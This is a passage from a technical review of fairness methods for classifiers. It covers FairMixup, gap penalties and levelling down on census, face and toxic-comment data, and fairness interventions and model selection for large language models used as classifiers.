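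The penalty may also have been too weak to have much effect. The researchers tried only two values of λ, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose between them using a single state and year. Maheshwari and colleagues tried values up to 100 on tweets and patient responses, and compared FairMixup with a baseline that already sampled groups equally. Adding the penalty and its blends brought little benefit there too.

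Balanced batches could also explain why these results differ from the original paper's. Chuang and Mroueh mainly compared FairMixup with gap regularisation, and they appear to have balanced the batches for both methods. Any harm from balancing would then affect both equally and leave FairMixup's lead unchanged.

FairMixup did help in the setting closest to its original design, with disabled people as the only group and employment as the task. All four versions improved the combined score there, by between 0.6% and 3.8%. However, the evidence is shaky. In the paper's appendix, the ΔDP version reduced the violation from 0.121 to 0.117, but one of the calibration versions raised it to 0.131. The appendix also shows that ordinary mixup left the violation unchanged, although its combined score fell by 23% in this test. On income, FairMixup did harm even with a single group.

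The violations for very small groups are mostly noise. On average, the smallest group in an employment dataset had 28.5 people. If a fifth of them were in the test set, about six people would be spread over ten score bands. A person with a score of 0.65 who is alone in a band produces an error of 0.35 or 0.65, however good the classifier is. The results for disabled people are more reliable because that group averages more than 6,000 people per income dataset.

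The type of data doesn't by itself explain why the results differ between tests. In FairMixup's defence, text embeddings may also blend better than census columns. The income data has 531 occupation codes, and an average of a nurse and a lorry driver has no real occupation. Chuang and Mroueh cite earlier work in which blends of a network's internal representations corresponded to smooth, meaningful changes in the input, and on photographs they got better results by blending internal representations than by blending pixels. But their census experiment blended raw columns and still favoured FairMixup, while the tests on tweets and patient responses blended BERT embeddings and mostly did not.

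### Faces: two groups, both worse off

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". Chuang and Mroueh tested FairMixup on three of these attributes, with men and women as the groups, and found a much better trade-off between average precision (AP) and group gaps than with the other methods.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) measured decisions instead in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. In their original table, the unpenalised baseline has an accuracy of 92.74% and a DEO of 7.97 points, while FairMixup has an accuracy of 88.46% and a DEO of 3.58 points. *OxonFair* reprints these two results side by side.

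The table below gives averages over 13 attributes, including the catch rates for the gender that did better on each attribute and the gender that did worse. FairMixup has its own baseline because its experiments used a smaller network and larger images. The gap penalty here is the squared difference between the two genders' average scores on truly positive examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Catch rate, better-served | Catch rate, worse-served | DEO |
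|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, for gap penalty | 92.47 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| Gap penalty | 91.05 | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 |
| Unpenalised, for FairMixup | 92.74 | 80.89 | 72.92 | 7.97 |
| FairMixup | 88.46 | 47.85 | 44.27 | 3.58 |

FairMixup cut DEO by 55% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The overall catch rate fell from 79% to 47%, with large drops in both groups, which is worse than the usual levelling down. If both groups' catch rates had fallen by that same proportion, DEO would have dropped to 4.7 points, so the lower catch rate alone could account for about three quarters of the narrowing. The accuracy gap between the groups widened from 2.4 to 4.1 points.

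The gap penalty did better relative to its own baseline, reducing DEO by 70% and accuracy by 1.4 points. It was designed to reduce this specific gap, but it also lowered the catch rate in both groups.

Zietlow and colleagues argue that this result is typical of large networks, because once a network has memorised its training data, a penalty on training errors can't control the gap on new examples. The Oxford researchers later gave the same reason. A penalty like this can still narrow the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone, since a classifier that guesses at random has a DEO of zero.

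Zietlow and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict Chuang and Mroueh's. A classifier can have a high AP while scoring most of the positive faces below 0.5, and a lower threshold would then recover some of the lost catch rate. Zietlow and colleagues also chose the version of each classifier with the best accuracy for the worse-served group, not the one with the best trade-off.

### Blended faces as extra training data

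Zietlow and colleagues also tested blending without a fairness penalty. Their method, g-SMOTE, uses an image generator to blend a photograph with several similar ones that have the same label, then adds the resulting artificial face to the training data. Accuracy rose from 92.47% to 92.64%, and accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 90.14% to 90.35%. But DEO also rose, from 12.5 to 15.1 points. As with ordinary mixup on the census data, blending improved one measure without closing the gap in catch rates.

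In a second experiment, the researchers divided the photographs by gender and label, repeatedly checked which of the four combinations had the lowest accuracy on held-out data, and added blended faces for that combination. The table shows averages over 32 attributes.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, worst of four combinations | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| Blending everywhere | 87.27 | 61.84 | 21.91 |
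| Blending for the worst combination | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing where to add examples. This form of balancing worked far better than the one in the census tests, probably in part because it took the label into account. Adding photographs of men in general does little for a classifier that misses a particular kind of man, such as men with wavy hair.

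### The 2026 vision benchmark

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared bias-reduction methods on seven image datasets. They didn't test FairMixup, but they did test methods based on two of its ingredients: gap regularisation, which penalises differences between groups, and a version of mixup that blends examples from different groups. They searched 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, far more than most earlier studies.

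The table gives the paper's CelebA results, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the groups were men and women. The gaps are in percentage points, converted from the paper's fairness scores. RandAugment alters training images at random, for example by rotating them, and ignores group labels.

| Training | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 86.57 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Mixup across groups | 85.61 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
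| Gap penalty | 85.62 | 24.1 | 12.1 |
| RandAugment | 86.72 | 32.6 | 36.5 |

Mixup and the gap penalty lowered accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, but the penalty reduced ΔEO by two thirds and mixup by less than a third. In the census tests, by contrast, mixup helped and the penalty added almost nothing. The two studies measured different things, and Tan and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 5, ten times the largest value in the census tests.

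The gap penalty's advantage came at the expense of individual groups. Tan and colleagues compared each method, group by group, with a carefully tuned unpenalised classifier. Gap regularisation did worse than this baseline for both groups on five of the seven datasets and better for both on none. Mixup did better for both on three and worse for both on three. RandAugment did better for both on all seven, and Tan and colleagues recommend trying this kind of augmentation before specialised fairness methods. On CelebA, however, RandAugment left the group gaps almost unchanged.

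The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, also affected the gaps. Without any penalty, ΔEO on CelebA ranged from 36.2 to 41.5 points across four common optimisers, while accuracy varied by only about half a point. A fairness method can therefore appear to narrow a gap by several points only because the researchers tuned it more carefully than its baseline.

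## Penalties on large language models used as classifiers

A developer can skip training and simply ask a large language model whether a comment is toxic. The program places the comment inside a question that calls for a yes or a no. It then reads the scores a and b that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and converts them into a toxicity score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

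Gap regularisation and FairMixup both add a term to a training loss, so neither can be applied when a large language model is used as a classifier without training it. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders also can't see the weights. A developer who can read the model's final-layer activations can still apply a penalty by training a small classifier on them, as the earlier experiments did with a frozen BERT.

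### False positives with PaLM 2

Atwood and colleagues tried both arrangements on Civil Comments, using the smaller of two versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They trained a logistic regression on the model's embeddings of 405,130 comments and tested on 21,577. The table shows the false positive rate for comments mentioning each group, divided by the rate for the majority group in the same category. For religion, the majority group is Christians.

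| Comments mentioning | Prompted model | Classifier trained on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Latino people | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The ratios are the same in the revised paper, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024), which became a workshop paper in 2025.

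Training moved the ratio further from 1 for ten of the fifteen groups in the full results. A likely reason is that the logistic regression learned which groups attract toxic comments in this dataset, just as Jigsaw's early models learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. But, as with the p-rule, a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap. False positive rates of 19% and 10% differ by 9 points, while rates of 9% and 4% have a higher ratio but differ by 5 points. Atwood and colleagues don't report the rates behind their ratios.

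A comment counted as toxic if even one rater called it toxic, whereas the usual rule requires half of the raters. No rater had called the harmless comments in this test toxic, so disputed labels are less likely to explain the false positives.

A more recent model shows a gap in the same direction. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to classify Civil Comments. The model flagged comments mentioning Muslims 22.8 percentage points more often than those mentioning Christians. This is a ΔDP on decisions, so part of it may reflect a real difference in base rates. The estimate also depends heavily on which comments an auditor holds. When the researchers divided the comments very unevenly among 20 simulated auditors, many found a gap in the opposite direction.

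### Penalty, correction or instruction

Atwood and colleagues compared three ways of narrowing the gap in false positive rates for Muslims and Jews:

- **A penalty during training.** They added MinDiff, the MMD penalty from Prost and colleagues, to the loss of the logistic regression.
- **A correction afterwards.** They used FRAPPÉ, the method from Ţifrea and colleagues, to learn an adjustment to the scores of a finished classifier. This also works on the prompted model.
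- **An instruction in the prompt.** They appended "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision", or a longer version that named religious groups in general or Jewish people in particular.

They measured performance by the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, and they published the trade-offs only as curves. On the trained classifier, the penalty and the correction both narrowed the gap without a significant loss of performance, and the penalty generally had the better trade-off. Ţifrea and colleagues had found the opposite on census data when few examples had group labels. Here every training comment had them, so the penalty was much less likely to overfit.

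The performance measure pools all comments, so it may hide harm to small groups. For example, a remedy that lowered the scores of all comments about Muslims would let through more abuse of Muslims but might barely change overall ranking quality. The paper doesn't report the share of abusive comments caught for each group, which would reveal this.

Both versions of the paper conclude that the instructions had little or no effect on fairness. But the first version's introduction reports that, with the prompts, the false positive rates for both groups were about 40% above the rate for Christians. For Muslims, that would be a large improvement on 89%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the curves and the conclusion. The researchers say the failure was to be expected, because a group gap depends on many decisions taken together, and a model that judges one comment at a time has no information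 about how often it flags each group. They tried only three wordings on one model, though, so a better prompt may exist.

Unlike the penalty, the correction doesn't require access to the internals of the language model that classifies the comments, because it can use embeddings from a different, much smaller model. Atwood and colleagues trained a correction for the smaller PaLM 2 using 128-number embeddings from a model built on Google News, and the trade-off was only slightly worse than with PaLM 2's own embeddings. The same correction narrowed the gap when they applied it to the larger PaLM 2, but performance fell more.

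### A fair classifier built from a model's answers

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) use a fairness penalty with a closed model by asking the model about the group as well as the label, then training a small classifier on its answers.

For Civil Comments, the program prompts the model with six questions about each comment: whether it is toxic, and whether it mentions each of five religions. Suppose the only religion asked about were Islam, and the model gave a probability of 0.3 that a comment is toxic and 0.9 that it mentions Islam. The program treats the two as independent and multiplies to get four probabilities: 0.27 for toxic and mentioning Islam, 0.03 for toxic and not mentioning it, 0.63 for not toxic and mentioning it, and 0.07 for not toxic and not mentioning it. With five religions, there are 2⁵ × 2 = 64 probabilities. A logistic regression adjusts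 them to match the true labels in the training data, and the adjusted numbers become the input to a fairness method.

The design follows from a mathematical result. For the usual fairness criteria, the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the gap depends on the text only through the probabilities of the label and the group. If the language model estimated these probabilities exactly, nothing else in the comment would improve the classifier. The Oxford researchers' thresholds for BERT relied on the same two probabilities.

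Xian and colleagues tested three fairness methods, including MinDiff, on the answers of two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. Their text tasks were occupation prediction on Bias in Bios and toxicity on Civil Comments, each with 20,000 training examples. They summarised each trade-off curve in one number:

area = ∫₀ᵛ (v − u) × max(0, T(u) − b) du, divided by ∫₀ᵛ (v − u) × (1 − b) du.

Here T(u) is the best accuracy achievable with a gap of at most u, b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and v is the gap of the most accurate classifier found. A classifier that never flags anything scores zero, however small its gap. The factor (v − u) gives more weight to accuracy at small gaps.

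By this measure, classifiers trained on the models' answers did better than those trained on the same models' embeddings. The method also worked with GPT-4o, whose embeddings are not available. Xian and colleagues attribute the advantage of answers over embeddings mainly to the number of inputs. Llama 3.1 8B produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a classifier trained on a few thousand examples can easily overfit. They also varied the size of the training set on census income data, where the answers supply only four numbers. The answers gave the best results with fewer than 1,000 examples, but embeddings did better when data were plentiful.

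That experiment may not explain the text results, since 20,000 comments is well above the number at which the answers lost their lead on census data. The weighting also matters, because the researchers introduced it partly in response to MinDiff trained on embeddings of Civil Comments, which was very accurate but had a poor trade-off at small gaps. A site willing to accept a moderate gap might therefore prefer the embeddings. With hundreds of thousands of labelled comments, as Atwood and colleagues had, embeddings might be better at any gap, though neither paper tests this.

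When the researchers dropped the questions about the group and used only the model's answers about occupation or toxicity, the trade-offs were no worse on either text task. For Bias in Bios, the 28 occupation scores already predict a person's gender with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, so the fairness method could still learn to correct for gender.

The starting gap on Civil Comments is only 0.007 because the measure multiplies each group's deviation from the average false positive rate by the share of all comments that are harmless and mention that group. If those shares added up to 0.1, a score of 0.007 would mean an average deviation of 7 percentage points.

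### FairToT and the order to give equal scores

FairToT does without any training. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, designed it to intervene only when a language model's scores seem to depend on which group a sentence names. The program replaces the group in a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with several groups in turn, and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate speech. It then calculates a risk score. With V for the variance of the scores across groups, and W for a measure of how unevenly the model treats each group from one sentence to the next,

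risk = 2V + W/2.

If the risk is 0.35 or more, the program sends the versions back with instructions to judge the meaning, ignore the group and keep all scores within 0.02 of each other.

Ren and colleagues give an example in which the model's confidence scores for a hateful sentence are 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After the intervention they are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. The gap nearly disappears, but mostly through levelling down, because the scores for Black people and immigrants fall. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would have caught two of the three versions before the intervention and none after.

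In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from extremist accounts, the average variance across groups fell from about 0.12 to about 0.00007. The second number largely results from the instructions, which have the model add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in rotation to avoid identical scores. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067. The result therefore shows that the model followed the order to give equal scores, not that it judges the sentences more fairly.

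The trigger also seems not to work as described. In the example above, V is 0.006. With W at 0.15, a typical value in these tests, the risk is 0.09, far below 0.35, so FairToT would leave the scores unchanged. To reach the threshold, V would have to be about 0.14, a standard deviation of 0.37 between groups. The average V in the test was also lower than that. Yet if FairToT had skipped even one sentence in a hundred with a variance of 0.1, the average variance afterwards would have been above 0.001. The published averages must therefore come almost entirely from sentences that received the second prompt.

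These results include no accuracy figure because every sentence in the test was implicit hate speech. A model that output 0.5 for every sentence would have had a variance of zero.

### Fifty-six models and the smallest gap

A comparison in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small gap means little by itself. It reanalyses the answers of 56 language models, all from 2023 or earlier, to 2,000 questions about whether a Civil Comments passage was toxic. Half of the passages mention Black people, half mention white people, and 29.4% of all the passages are toxic.

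OPT-66B, a model that Meta released in 2022, has a ΔDP of 0.2 percentage points, one of the smallest in the list, but its accuracy is only 29.5%. A model that labelled every passage toxic would be right about 29.4% of the time, so OPT-66B almost certainly labelled nearly every passage toxic regardless of content, which is why its gap between the races is so small. The 0.1-point difference in accuracy is about two passages out of 2,000, and the 0.2-point gap is two passages out of the 1,000 for each race. Both figures would fit a model that labelled all but two passages toxic.

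Four other models have a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%, which is exactly the share of harmless passages. They must have called everything, or nearly everything, harmless. They were still more accurate than 46 of the other models, and the most accurate model beat them by only 1.6 points. Balanced accuracy would be about 50% for OPT-66B and for these four.

Kher and colleagues want to choose the model with the highest accuracy − λ × ΔDP, where λ sets the trade-off. Gap regularisation makes the same trade-off, but here the developer chooses among finished models instead of training one. The last column shows the result at λ = 1.

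| Model | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP (points) | Accuracy − ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct-3B | 72.2 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0 | 23.1 | 48.9 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | 70.6 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| OPT-66B | 29.5 | 0.2 | 29.3 |

RedPajama scores highest when λ is below about 0.13, and Falcon scores highest from there up to 0.3. For any larger λ, the formula selects a filter that never flags anything. This happens even if the developer values a one-point reduction in the gap at only slightly more than 0.3 points of accuracy. Replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy would make useless filters score much worse, though the formula would still select them if λ were large enough.

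Newer models show the same problem on Bias in Bios. Kher and colleagues asked 16 open models to name the occupation in each of 30,000 biographies, and measured the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between men's and women's shares of each predicted occupation. Even a perfect classifier would have some gap by this measure, because the men and women in these biographies differ in their actual occupations. SmolLM2-1.7B had the smallest gap, 13.3 points, but its accuracy was 28.7%, slightly below the 30.0% it would have reached by always answering "professor". The most accurate model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 74.6% with a gap of 23.5 points.

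### The missing tests on current models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that applies FairMixup to a current language model, or that uses gap regularisation to train one as a comment classifier. Both tests are technically possible on an open model, because a developer can blend or penalise its embeddings as Chuang and Mroueh did with BERT's.

The closest case is gap regularisation on census and credit records written out as text. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a string of 50 artificial tokens placed before each record. The loss combined ΔDP on scores between men and women with a term that kept the answers close to those the model gave without the soft prompt, so the method needed no true labels. It does need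 gradients from inside the model, so it cannot be used on closed models.

Cherepanova and colleagues also automated the search for a fairness instruction. A language model writes an instruction, receives the rates at which the classifier then selects men and women, and writes another, for 100 rounds. The fixed prompts on PaLM 2 lacked this information about group rates. The researchers report that their methods improved demographic parity while keeping overall performance high. However, they chose the best prompts by measuring the gap on the test data, so those prompts look fairer than they would be on new records. They also checked accuracy on only 50 labelled examples, which gives a standard error of almost 6 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

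Recent work still uses gap regularisation, but on simpler classifiers. Kher and colleagues trained logistic regressions with a squared version of the penalty as some of the candidates in their tests on tabular data. On census income data, with white and non-white people as the groups, one of these models reduced ΔDP from 9.2 to 0.4 points and accuracy from 85.4% to 84.5%. On court records used to predict reoffending, the heaviest penalty reduced ΔDP between Black and white defendants from 26.2 to 6.4 points, but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 57.5%, only a few points above the 52.9% achieved by predicting that nobody reoffends.
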